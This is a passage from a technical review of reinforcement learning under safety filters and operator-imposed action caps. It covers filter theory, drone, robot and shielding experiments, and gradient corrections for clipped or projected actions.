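The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe request, so a projection and a fallback controller can both qualify. An overcautious layer doesn't qualify, because it also changes safe requests. If the small plant must stay at or below 2 degrees, a request for 3 units at the set point is safe because the next temperature is 1.5, but the barrier function that lets the margin shrink by at most half per step would raise that request to 4.

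The *filtered decision process* is the bounded plant treated as its own decision process, in which both rewards and next states depend on the executed action φ(x, u). Oh and colleagues prove three results about learning in this process.

The first consideration is safety. If every training run starts in the safe set, the filter keeps the plant there, no matter how bad the current policy is.

Training with the filter in place can also preserve convergence guarantees. If the plant, the reward and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded, the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process. An algorithm proven to converge on such processes therefore converges here too, as long as its other conditions hold, such as trying each action often enough. Most deep-learning algorithms have no such proof.

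The third is optimality. The best value in the filtered process satisfies

V(x) = max over all requests u of [ r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E V(x') ]

and the best value that any safe policy can reach in the original process satisfies

V(x) = max over safe actions v of [ r(x, v) + γ E V(x') ]

Here r is the reward and E V(x') is the average value of the next state. The filter executes only safe actions, and the policy can have any safe action executed by requesting it, so both maxima are over the same set of executed actions. With a discount factor below 1, each equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. A policy within a given amount of the best filtered value is therefore within the same amount of the best safe value, if the same filter corrects its requests in deployment.

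On the small plant with the 2-degree limit, the policy can request any action from 0 to 20 at x = 2, but the executed action is always between 5.6 and 20. The best action is 9.6, which brings the plant to its set point in one step, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

Oh and colleagues call the resulting policy "filter-agnostic" in the sense that it gets no model of the filter, no signal when the filter acts and no penalty for corrections. The policy still trains with the filter in place throughout.

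### What an operator cap does to the assumptions

An operator cap is not a perfect filter, because it blocks some safe actions, such as the 6 units of cooling that hold the small plant at its set point.

If the cap is fixed, most of the argument still holds. Clipping maps every request to a value between 0 and 4 and doesn't change requests already in that range, so the two equations still agree if "safe" is replaced with "allowed by the cap". A learner can converge, but only to the best policy the cap allows. The theorem doesn't ensure that the cap is well chosen. From the set point, the best policy under this cap has a discounted cost of 316, compared with zero for the best policy without a cap.

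A cap can also conflict with a limit on the state. At a load of 3, even the most cooling the cap allows lets the temperature rise towards 10 from any lower starting temperature. If the temperature must also stay at or below 2, no state is safe forever, and the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the safe set isn't empty.

A cap does more damage if it changes over time and the learner's state doesn't include it. The convergence proof needs a filter that stays the same over time, and the operator breaks this condition by changing such a cap. With the frozen policy, the true cost from x = 2 is 394 under the cap and 4.67 without it. A critic trained on this state equally often in long capped and uncapped periods will settle near their average, 199, which is wrong in both.

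Adding the current cap to the policy's inputs fixes this if the cap changes in a stable pattern and the training data cover the caps that will occur. *AnySafe* (2025) offers some support from a related problem. Its safety filter takes the constraint as an input and was trained on many different constraints, and it performed about as well as a filter trained for one fixed constraint. The result is only an analogy, because the network was a filter and not a policy.

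### Results on simulated cars

Oh and colleagues tested their recipe in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a car with two driven wheels had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible while staying inside a wall. They used the soft actor-critic learning algorithm and did five training runs for each method.

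They used two approximate filters. One used a learned estimate of how safe a state is and had no guarantee. The other simulated the requested action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the request only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. For comparison, they trained soft actor-critic without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation, which maximises reward subject to a limit on expected violations.

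With the simulating filter, the cars committed no violations while learning either task. The other filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those without. On the circle task, the cars also learned much faster with the simulating filter and reached the highest return. On the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids all obstacles anyway, the simulating filter sped up learning less. Constrained policy optimisation earned much less on that task than the other methods in the same number of steps, though its return eventually caught up.

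The violation counts begin only after the filter is ready. Learning the fallback policy took 2 million simulated steps, twenty times the 100,000 steps allowed for the goal task. The experiment also does not test adding the same filter to a policy that was trained without it, which is the comparison that matters most to someone who already has a trained policy.

### The Crazyflie experiments

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made that comparison with a Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. In simulation, it had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds, with 50 control steps per second and a maximum return of 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so the drone could not follow the whole path without breaking them. A predictive safety filter looked 20 steps ahead.

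The baseline policies trained without the filter and used it only during evaluation. For the other policies, the filter corrected actions during training, a penalty applied to the squared correction, and each episode started from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. Each setting had five training runs, and the evaluation used 100 starting states.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Input rate of change, filter on | Training steps outside limits |
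|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The input rate of change measures chattering, the rapid switching that occurs when a policy repeatedly outputs actions that the filter overrides. Training with the filter at a correction weight of 1 more than halved this rate and raised the return by about 7%. But training without the filter, using only a plain penalty for violations, produced nearly three-quarters of that gain in return and even less chattering. The remaining 3.8-point difference in return is small compared with the spread within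 each setting.

The filter's clearest advantage was that it cut violations during training from most steps to about one in 450. The few that remained occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the solver could always find an answer. When they tested the three changes separately, filtering the actions removed most of the violations, the penalty reduced chattering, and the safe starting states did most to speed up learning.

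Training with filtered actions and safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training to pass a return of 200. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long to compute, so a run in a simulator might take twice as long. On a slow chiller plant, only the saving in steps matters.

The researchers then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. The unpenalised baseline scored 263.5, the baseline with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and the policy trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 scored 316.1. The filter-trained policy's 20% gain over the unpenalised baseline was well above the gain in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that this is because the real drone's filter was more cautious and so changed the conditions more. The penalised baseline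 again came close to the filter-trained policy and flew more smoothly, with an input rate of change of 143.8 against 199.9.

Based on these results, training under the filter is modestly better than using a good violation penalty when the policy learns in a simulator, where violations do no harm. If the policy has to learn on real equipment, the violation rates alone are reason enough to train under the filter.

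### Robots that play against each other

A later study found a much larger benefit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter in place and kept it in deployment.

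They also extended the theorem to two players. If both have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The proof again relies on the fact that a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged.

The comparison methods trained without the filter. One ended the episode at a violation, and another subtracted a penalty. The other two, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method that adjusts a penalty automatically, enforced a budget for violations. Wu and colleagues tested each trained policy with and without the filter. The results below come from simulations of a version in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

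| Training method | Wins as trained | Wins with filter added | Safe games as trained | Safe games with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Violation penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian method | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and stayed safe in 87.9%. Adding the filter after training made three of the four other policies safer but lowered the win rates of three by 10 to 22 percentage points. In the symmetric version of the game, adding it after training made all four safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points, leaving them at least 20 points behind the policy trained with it. According to Wu and colleagues, policies trained without the filter kept selecting unsafe actions in some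 states, so the filter intervened often and made them play worse.

The policy trained with the filter also did best when a real robot played against a human. It completed its task in seven of ten trials in each role, while the best alternative completed five as attacker and six as defender. These are differences of one or two games, and the trials didn't include the policies with a late filter.

The benefit was probably larger for the robots than for the drone because the robots had more actions to choose from. A robot that can't cut a corner safely may feint or turn earlier, whereas the drone had a prescribed path. Capping a plant with a dozen interacting settings is more like the robots' case, but training with the bound in place gains nothing when the cap limits the small plant's only input.

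### Starting under the bound

A safety layer can also speed up early learning, because it removes trials that end in failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studied grid tasks in which the learner sees only part of its surroundings. In a maze with traps, random moves led to a crash after about 12 steps. With a shield, random moves reached the goal after about 47 steps, so the learner received its first rewards early. In another task, escaping a faster robot, the shield rarely had to restrict anything and made little difference.

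*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also reports that unshielded learners in a grid with lava eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. In a grid with a pursuer, they never learned to escape. However, *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) warns that frequent or abrupt corrections can disturb the policy's updates during training.

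An operator cap gives this head start only if the actions it excludes were bad. On the small plant, the cap excludes the only actions that could hold the set point.

### Policies that depend on the bound

A policy trained under a bound may perform badly without it. The theorem allows this because it doesn't account for what the policy would do unfiltered. Under the small plant's cap, a policy that always requests 20 units performs exactly as well as the frozen policy. If the operator lifts the cap when the plant is at 10 degrees, the frozen policy brings it to 4, 1.6 and 0.64 over the next three steps. The policy that always requests 20 takes it to 2, -5.2 and -11.7, and the temperature keeps falling until the policy learns to request less or somebody steps in.

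The drone results show the same fault. With a correction weight of 1, the policy's return fell from 214.1 with the filter to 31.2 without it. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same either way, but it varied far more between runs without the filter. Even at the highest weight, the unfiltered drone broke some limits.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, examined dependence on the filter on a larger scale. They trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with the filter on and off. On the pendulum, policies trained with a filter but no penalty for its interventions balanced just as well with the filter off. In two-dimensional docking, with a filter that handed over to a backup controller, policies trained without the penalty succeeded in 92% of trials with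 the filter and 34% without it. For policies trained with the penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with the penalty succeeded in 89% of trials with the filter and 92% without it. Whether a policy became dependent varied with the random seed, so one successful test without the filter doesn't show that the next training run will produce a policy that works without it.

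Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a filter and penalising safety violations was the most reliable way to get a policy that works without one. If training itself had to be safe, they preferred to train with the filter and penalise the policy when the filter intervened.

Penalizing an agent for blocked actions doesn't always prepare it to act without the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared game-playing agents over 1,000 games each. Agents trained under a shield did worse without it than an agent that had never had one, even when they had lost 100 points for each blocked action during training. The paper's suggested reason is that the penalty falls on an action that might lead to a violation some steps later, so the agent never experiences the violation itself. With the shield on, all the agents performed about equally well.

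Removing the bound gradually is another remedy. In the grid tasks of Carr and colleagues, one group of learners lost its shield abruptly after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. For another group, the probability that the shield was on fell slowly to zero, so the learners began to experience the results of their own mistakes while the shield still prevented most of them. The table gives violations averaged over six tasks.

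| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Gradual removal still allowed some violations, so for dangerous equipment it belongs in a simulator.

A policy's dependence on the bound does no harm if the bound is permanent, and a designer may even make use of that dependence. The policies in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both an action and how long to hold it. Those trained with a safety filter could hold actions longer, and those trained without one needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode.

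*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a less demanding form of retraining. It addresses the problem that an unadapted policy can keep the filter permanently active and drive the plant far from its intended behaviour. The method projects the policy's actions onto the safe action set and trains the policy to imitate the results, using a fixed set of recorded data. This suits a permanent safety limit but not a temporary one. Applied to the small plant's temporary cap, it would teach the policy to request 4 units wherever it now requests more. The corrections would disappear, but the plant would stay at 10 degrees after the operator had lifted the cap.

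If the cap is temporary, the simplest safeguard is to store the old policy's parameters and restore them when the cap is removed. Before restoring them, the engineer should check that the old policy can recover from the temperature the plant has reached by then.

### A decision rule

The following rule takes the questions in the order in which they can save work.

1. Simulate the frozen policy under the bound and compare it with a planner that takes the bound into account. If the two perform about equally well, leave the policy alone. If both perform badly, the operator has to change the bound or the load, because no training will help.
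2. If the bound will be gone before anyone could retrain and test a new policy, keep the old one and have a trusted controller take over when the plant leaves the range of the training data.
3. If the bound is fixed and the planner does clearly better, retrain under exactly the bound that will apply in deployment. Include a correction penalty if the bound may ever be lifted, test the new policy with the bound off in simulation, and keep the old parameters.
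4. If the bound changes often, make its current value an input to the policy and train in simulation over the whole range of values, including no bound.
5. If there is no policy yet and it must learn on the real plant, use a safety layer from the first step. In a simulator, start with a penalty for violations, and add training under the layer if the policy still triggers frequent corrections.

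## Updating a policy when different requests have the same effect

Retraining under a bound adjusts a policy according to the results of its requests. Under the small plant's cap of 4, requests for 5, 6 and 12 all have the same effect, so the learner cannot compare their results to find out which is better. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Its effect on a policy depends on whether the policy draws its requests at random or makes one fixed request in each state.

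### What random exploration learns under a cap

A *Gaussian policy* outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws its request from the normal distribution they define. Suppose the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1 at the small plant's set point. The limit of 4 is two standard deviations below the mean, so about 97.7% of requests exceed it and reach the plant as 4.

The ordinary policy gradient moves the mean by the average of

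A × (u - μ) / σ²

Here A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted. The other factor is the *score*, the derivative of the log-density log π(u) with respect to the mean. All requests above 4 have the same advantage, so their positive and negative scores nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.055.

The useful information comes from the other 2.3% of requests. Near the cap, each unit of missing cooling adds about 17.5 to the discounted cost. Raising the mean by one unit makes these requests rarer, which at first lowers the expected cost by about 0.4. If the critic's estimate for this state is wrong by 10, a modest error when the true cost is 316, the error multiplies every score and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 per request. Averaging that noise down to 0.4, the size of the signal, takes about 600 requests.

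The correct gradient here pushes the mean further above the cap, because full cooling is the best allowed action and a higher mean makes accidental requests for less cooling rarer. The gradient soon becomes small, because at a mean of 7 only about one request in 740 falls below the cap of 4.

A mean far above the cap becomes a problem when conditions change. If the load drops to 1.5 degrees per step, holding the set point takes only 3 units of cooling, and the policy's mean should come down from 6. Only 2.3% of its requests provide evidence of this. With a mean of 8, hardly any would, and a policy that always requests exactly 6 would get no evidence.

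### The clipped-action estimator

Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove much of this noise. Let h be an upper limit and q(u) the value of a request in the present state. Every request above h has the value q(h), so the policy gradient splits into two parts:

E[ q(u) ∇log π(u) ] = E[ q(u) ∇log π(u); u < h ] + q(h) E[ ∇log π(u); u ≥ h ]

The condition after each semicolon restricts the average to the requests that meet it, with all others counting as zero. Since π ∇log π equals ∇π, the last average is the integral of ∇π over all requests from h upwards. That integral is the derivative of the probability of reaching the limit:

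∇P(u ≥ h) = P(u ≥ h) × ∇log P(u ≥ h)

The learner can therefore give every clipped request the same score, ∇log P(u ≥ h), without changing the average gradient estimate. In software, the log-probability of reaching or exceeding the limit replaces the log-density whenever a request is clipped. A lower limit works the same way.

The estimator is still unbiased, and its variance is lower because it replaces the scattered scores beyond the limit with their mean. The variance stays the same only if those scores were already equal. In the example, each clipped request now has a score of 0.055 instead of some value from -2 upwards. The noise from the critic's error falls from 10 to 3.7 per request, and nearly all the remaining noise comes from the few requests below the cap. About 80 requests now give as precise an estimate as 600 did before.

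The limits may depend on the state, so an operator cap can change as long as the state includes it. With several control variables, the proof requires the policy to draw each one independently and each to have its own range, so it doesn't cover a joint limit such as u1 + u2 ≤ 6. *Marginal Policy Gradients* gives a stronger guarantee of lower variance and extends the idea to actions that are directions.

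Fujita and Maeda tested the estimator on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 training runs of a million steps for each combination of task and algorithm. Their results table shows significant gains on seven tasks with PPO and on four with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update may move the policy, though the counts in the paper's text differ. PPO may have benefited more because it used batches of 64 actions, while TRPO used batches of 5,000. In a simpler test, the gain almost disappeared when the batch size rose from 5 to 100. The estimator is easy to add, but it is unlikely to help much when each update already uses plenty of data.

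### Different meanings of "bias"

Clipping leaves the ordinary gradient unbiased, although several papers seem to contradict the proof. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) argues that clipping biases the gradient, and *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), on a skateboarding robot, repeats the argument. The claim depends on treating the value of the sampled action and the value of the action at the limit as different. On a plant capped at 4, they are the same, because a request for 7 has the same effect as a request for 4. The gradient would be biased only as an estimate for a plant that could execute the 7.

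As the logging example showed, computing the score from the executed action introduces a bias. More data won't remove it, so the policy update needs to use the logged request.

*Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias" to mean a tendency to choose actions at the limits whatever the task requires. A Gaussian policy with clipping has this tendency even when its gradient is correct, because clipping replaces every request beyond a limit with the limit itself. The learner then collects most of its experience at that limit and, unless the results are clearly bad, shifts its mean further in the same direction. On a simulated running robot with action limits of -1 and 1, the largest means reached absolute values of 3 to 5.

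Widening the distribution helps only a little once the mean is outside the range. For a mean of 6 and a range from 0 to 4, a standard deviation of about 3.8 keeps the most requests within the range, but 76% still end up at one limit or the other. Lee and colleagues note that the clipped-action estimator leaves the share of actions at the limits about as high as before, as expected for a method that reduces noise without changing the average update.

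### Truncated distributions

A *truncated Gaussian* draws only from the allowed range. Its density is the ordinary Gaussian density between the limits, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. Each request is then executed unchanged, so aliasing disappears.

On the small plant, however, this policy has difficulty requesting full cooling. Lee and colleagues keep the distribution's location parameter inside the range to avoid numerical trouble. With the location at 4 and a standard deviation parameter of 1, the policy draws from the lower half of a bell curve, and its average action is 3.2. The plant would warm to about 14 degrees above its set point instead of 10.

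Lee and colleagues found that the plain truncated policy may avoid the limits too much, which lowers performance somewhat. To counter this, they shrink the spread as the location approaches a limit. If the spread shrinks to a tenth at the cap, the small plant's average cooling rises to 3.92 and the plant settles at about 10.4 degrees. In simulated walking and manipulation tasks, both truncated versions used actions at the limits much less often than the ordinary Gaussian policy. The version with the adjusted spread generally performed better than the Gaussian policy and was competitive with other remedies.

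Truncation is easy when every setting has its own range, but the calculations are harder when a limit applies to several settings together. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, 2025) presents an efficient way to sample from truncated policies and reports significant gains on three benchmark tasks when the algorithm uses accurate estimates of the truncated distribution.

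### How an exploration bonus can push requests outwards

Many learners receive an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the policy's distribution spread out. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that this bonus can strongly affect how a policy uses its limits. They used PPO to train a policy to walk with 80 simulated leg muscles, each taking commands from 0 to 1. The policy walked well, but 89% of its executed commands were within 0.05 of a limit. With all randomness removed, 84% were still that close, and 82% of the policy's means were outside the range.

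Software usually calculates the entropy bonus from the requests. The bonus then favours a wider spread of requests even where the extra spread lies beyond the limits and adds no variety to the muscles' actions. It also doesn't move the mean back from a limit. If the software uses the entropy of the executed actions instead, a mean near a limit reduces the bonus because the actions vary less there.

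He and colleagues replaced clipping with a smooth function that squeezes every request into the allowed range. With an entropy bonus measured on the requests, 71% of commands were near a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus and 19% with the bonus measured on the executed actions. Penalties on the policy's mean also kept it inside the range, but that didn't determine how well the policy performed. On a second task, in which a simulated dog had to stand, two policies with nearly the same means differed by 129 points of return.

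These were the muscles' ordinary limits, not caps that an operator added later, but the same mechanism could raise a capped controller's requests. Before retraining under a cap, an engineer should therefore check whether the learning software measures entropy before or after the cap is applied.

### The direction that projection removes

When a safety layer projects a request onto a joint limit, it removes only part of the information in the request. With the limit u1 + u2 ≤ 6, projection subtracts half the excess from each setting. The requests (6, 4) and (7, 5) both become (4, 2), as does every request (4 + k, 2 + k) with k at least 0.

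For requests beyond the limit, the executed settings are

v1 = 3 + (u1 - u2)/2

v2 = 3 + (u2 - u1)/2

The *Jacobian*, the table of how much each executed setting changes with each requested one, is

| | Per unit of u1 | Per unit of u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in v1 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Change in v2 | -0.5 | 0.5 |

One row is the negative of the other, so the table has *rank 1*, which means the executed action can move along only one line. Raising u1 by 1 and lowering u2 by 1 has its full effect on the plant, while raising or lowering both by the same amount has none.

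Suppose the cost is (v1 - 1)² + 9(v2 - 4)². The best action, (1, 4), satisfies the limit v1 + v2 ≤ 6 and has zero cost. Starting from the request (6, 4), gradient steps through the projection lower the first setting and raise the second until the executed action is (1.9, 4.1). Lowering either setting would now reduce the cost at the same rate, but the projection cancels equal changes to both, so learning stops at a cost of 0.9. The requested settings still add up to 10, as they did at the start.

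The missing direction does less harm when the best allowed action lies on the limit. With the cost (v1 - 6)² + 9(v2 - 4)², the same procedure reaches that action, (2.4, 3.6). The request ends at (4.4, 5.6), so the safety layer still lowers each setting by 2.

More gradient information is lost when several limits bind at once. If the first setting also has a cap of 3, the request (7, 5) becomes (3, 3). Small changes to either requested value then have no effect, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero. The Jacobian is also zero for the small plant, which has a single cap, whenever the request exceeds 4.

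### The corrected gradients

Gros and colleagues derive the gradient for a policy that gives one definite request per state. It contains an extra matrix M:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇π(x) · M(x) · ∇q(x, v) ]

The critic's slope is taken at the executed action v. When no limit binds, M leaves the slope unchanged. When the binding limits leave no free direction, M is zero. In between,

M = N (NᵀHN)⁻¹ Nᵀ

The columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors along the binding limits, and Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. The matrix H accounts for how the limits curve. For straight limits, H drops out and M is NNᵀ. In the example, N is (1, -1)/√2, and M is the Jacobian in the table above. A curved limit also shrinks changes to the request along the remaining directions. If the allowed set is a disc of radius 1 and the request lies 3 from its centre, a small sideways change in the request reaches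 the plant at a third of its size.

Leaving out M generally biases the gradient. In the example with the best action at (2.4, 3.6), the critic's slope still points toward higher values of both settings after the executed action has reached the optimum, so without M the request would grow indefinitely. The executed action in that state wouldn't change, but the same network parameters also determine the requests in other states, so updating them could make the actions there worse.

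In the example whose best action is (1, 4), the uncorrected slope would help because it points back into the allowed set. The gradient that Gros and colleagues derive is correct for small changes to the policy, but when a request is well beyond the limit, small changes to it don't show that a much lower request would be better.

For policies that draw requests at random, the correction is simpler:

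∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log π(u | x) A(x, v) ]

This is the same rule as for logged actions, with the request u in the score and the executed action v in the advantage. It doesn't need a matrix because random requests sometimes fall inside the allowed set and provide information about the missing direction. If very few do, learning is slow for the same reason as with the capped Gaussian policy.

### The bound in the environment or in the policy

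A designer can treat the bound as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first arrangement, called safe environment reinforcement learning (SE-RL), the learner has access only to the action it requested, and the correction counts as part of the plant, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. In the second, called safe policy reinforcement learning (SP-RL), the correction is the policy's last layer, so the critic evaluates executed actions and the gradient passes through the projection.

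Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements. In either case, the policy computes a request, the projection turns it into an executed action, and the plant responds. Any policy in one arrangement has a counterpart in the other that executes the same actions. The result does not establish how easily an algorithm finds the best policy.

Even the training is identical in both arrangements for algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), that use random requests and a critic that estimates the value of states only, and that estimate the advantage from temporal-difference errors. The advantage estimate depends on the rewards and the states visited, and the score is computed from the request in both arrangements, so the same starting parameters lead to the same updates at every step.

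A deterministic policy usually needs a critic that values actions as well as states, and the critic's slope depends on where the bound is applied. If the environment applies it, an accurate critic is flat in the direction where changing the request has no effect, because requests such as (6, 4) and (7, 5) have the same value. If the policy applies it, the critic's slope may be informative, but the bound's rank-deficient Jacobian cancels part of it. If both critics were perfect, the chain rule would give the same policy update in either case.

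In practice, a network's estimates are never perfectly flat. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that these errors can help by leaving some slope where there should be none, whereas the Jacobian always removes that direction from the gradient. This is a reason to expect more trouble when the bound is in the policy, though the accidental slope may point the wrong way.

A single state of a drone-balancing task, in which the best action is allowed, illustrates how learning depends on where the bound is applied. Without a bound, 50 updates brought the policy to the best action. With the bound in the environment, the policy's requested actions never reached the allowed set. With the bound in the policy, they did not improve in the direction perpendicular to the limit.

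### Four ways to recover the missing direction

The usual remedy with the bound in the environment is a *correction penalty*, which replaces the reward r with

r - w‖u - v‖²

where the weight w sets the strength of the penalty. For the request (6, 4), the correction is (2, 2), and the penalty pushes both settings down with a strength of 4w. That is exactly the direction the projection removed. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also counts later corrections, and the policy learns to avoid states that lead to them.

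With a correction penalty, requests beyond the limit no longer all have the same value, so the clipped-action estimator cannot be applied unchanged. Fujita and Maeda therefore use the ordinary score for the immediate reward, including the penalty, and the clipped score for all later rewards.

When the bound is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward can't fix the Jacobian. Researchers instead add the squared correction to the policy's training loss, separately from the critic. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *per-sample loss*. Its gradient moves the request (6, 4) directly towards the limit, but the loss doesn't include later corrections, and the gradient shrinks to zero at the edge of the allowed set. In the example with the best action at (1, 4), it would bring the request only to about (1.9, 4.1).

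Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* as an alternative. This second critic takes the request as its input and estimates the discounted sum of present and future correction penalties. The policy update becomes

E[ ∇π(x) · M(x) · ∇q(x, v) ] - E[ ∇π(x) · ∇q_pen(x, u) ]

where q_pen is the penalty critic's estimate. Its gradient doesn't pass through the projection. It can also lead the policy into the interior of the allowed set, since a more moderate request now may prevent corrections later, even if the present correction is already zero.

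*Frank-Wolfe* updates do not use the projection's Jacobian. Markgraf and colleagues cite work by Lin and others that applies this older optimisation method to the zero-gradient problem. In general, a Frank-Wolfe step finds the allowed action that would be best if the critic's current slope held everywhere, then moves part of the way towards it. Every point on the way is allowed because the set of allowed actions is convex. An actor-critic method can then train the policy to imitate the improved action.

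Suppose both settings in the example must also be at least 0, and learning has stopped at (1.9, 4.1). Lowering either setting slightly would reduce the cost, so the target is (0, 0). Moving 3.5% of the way there gives about (1.83, 3.96) and lowers the cost from 0.9 to 0.71. A step of 10% would overshoot and raise the cost to about 1.4, so the step size must be chosen carefully.

### What the experiments found

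Markgraf and colleagues compared these arrangements on a pendulum, a two-dimensional drone, a robot moving among obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. They used A2C and twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), whose policy outputs a single request for each state. They trained each version seven times and tested it from ten random seeds. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for the remedies, but did not test Frank-Wolfe updates.

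The table gives the average returns with TD3, using the best weight for each remedy. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Task | Bound in environment | With correction penalty | Bound in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -11.5 | -13.2 | -10.5 | -8.1 | -7.5 |
| Drone | -49.4 | -42.8 | -66.3 | -49.3 | -44.3 |
| Robot among obstacles | -34.2 | -32.7 | -51.3 | -26.1 | -31.0 |
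| Building | -16.1 | -18.7 | -26.5 | -13.6 | -12.6 |

Without a remedy, the bound in the policy did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to several runs that failed to converge, but they don't say how many. They saw no such failures with the bound in the environment. Both remedies improved the returns of the bound in the policy on all four tasks. In the statistical tests for each task, at least one remedy matched or beat the combination of a penalty and the bound in the environment.

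The results varied widely around the averages. On the obstacle task, for example, the standard deviations were around 20 points for most versions. Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results also makes the remedies look better than they are. The advantage of the improved bound in the policy is therefore plausible but not large enough to settle the choice for a new plant.

Training also took between 3.5 and 12.5 times as long with the bound in the policy, for the same number of TD3 steps, depending mainly on how complex the projection was. The drone and building tasks were the slowest. As with the drone's safety filter, the extra time matters mainly in a simulator.

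With A2C, the two arrangements gave identical returns on every task, as the theory predicts. Remedies affected returns much more than the choice of arrangement did. On the pendulum, the return without a remedy was -177. The correction penalty raised it to -25 at a weight of 0.5 but only to -156 at a weight of 2, while the per-sample loss raised it to between -8 and -7 at every weight. On the drone, the penalty did better than the per-sample loss.

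The A2C results for the building are less reliable. The published returns for the per-sample loss are the same as those for TD3, and the returns for the penalty critic differ from those for the penalty, although the two methods should be equivalent there.

### When the best action lies on the bound

Penalizing corrections taught TD3 to avoid them on the building task, but it lowered the return at every penalty weight. The average number of corrections fell from 17.2 to 3.1 at the smallest weight and to zero at the two largest, while the return dropped from -16.1 to between -18.7 and -23.1.

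A large penalty on corrected requests can lead a policy to aim below the bound, even when the best allowed action is exactly at the bound. A request at the bound needs no correction and incurs no penalty, but a learner that explores can't request the bound exactly every time. If it aims there, some of its requests fall beyond the bound, and the large penalty on those outweighs the cooling lost by aiming lower.

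The small plant's set point shows the effect. Take a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1, count 17.5 for each unit of cooling below the cap of 4, and ignore penalties at later steps. The best mean request then depends on the weight:

| Penalty weight | Best mean request | Average executed cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 3.93 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.62 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.87 |

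With a weight of 100, the policy leaves unused more than a quarter of the cooling the cap allows. Lowering the random spread as training proceeds reduces the unused share. A truncated policy avoids the penalty but needs the same reduction in spread to use the full allowance.

Including later penalties in the critic can also lower the return, because the critic may favour a detour when the best route passes through states where corrections are frequent. In the obstacle task, the shortest route runs close to the obstacles. Adding a penalty with a weight of 2 lowered TD3's return from -34.2 to -48.1 and A2C's from -19.5 to -56.1. A2C's average number of interventions also rose from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to reduce them.

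The per-sample loss did best on the obstacle task with TD3, probably because it pulls requests only as far as the edge of the allowed set. The penalty critic did better on the balancing tasks, where the best actions are often well inside the limits. A wide range of penalty weights worked in the Crazyflie experiments, but the weight needs to be checked for each plant. An engineer can train policies with several weights and compare their average executed actions and their returns, excluding the penalty. If corrections disappear while the return falls, the weight is too high.

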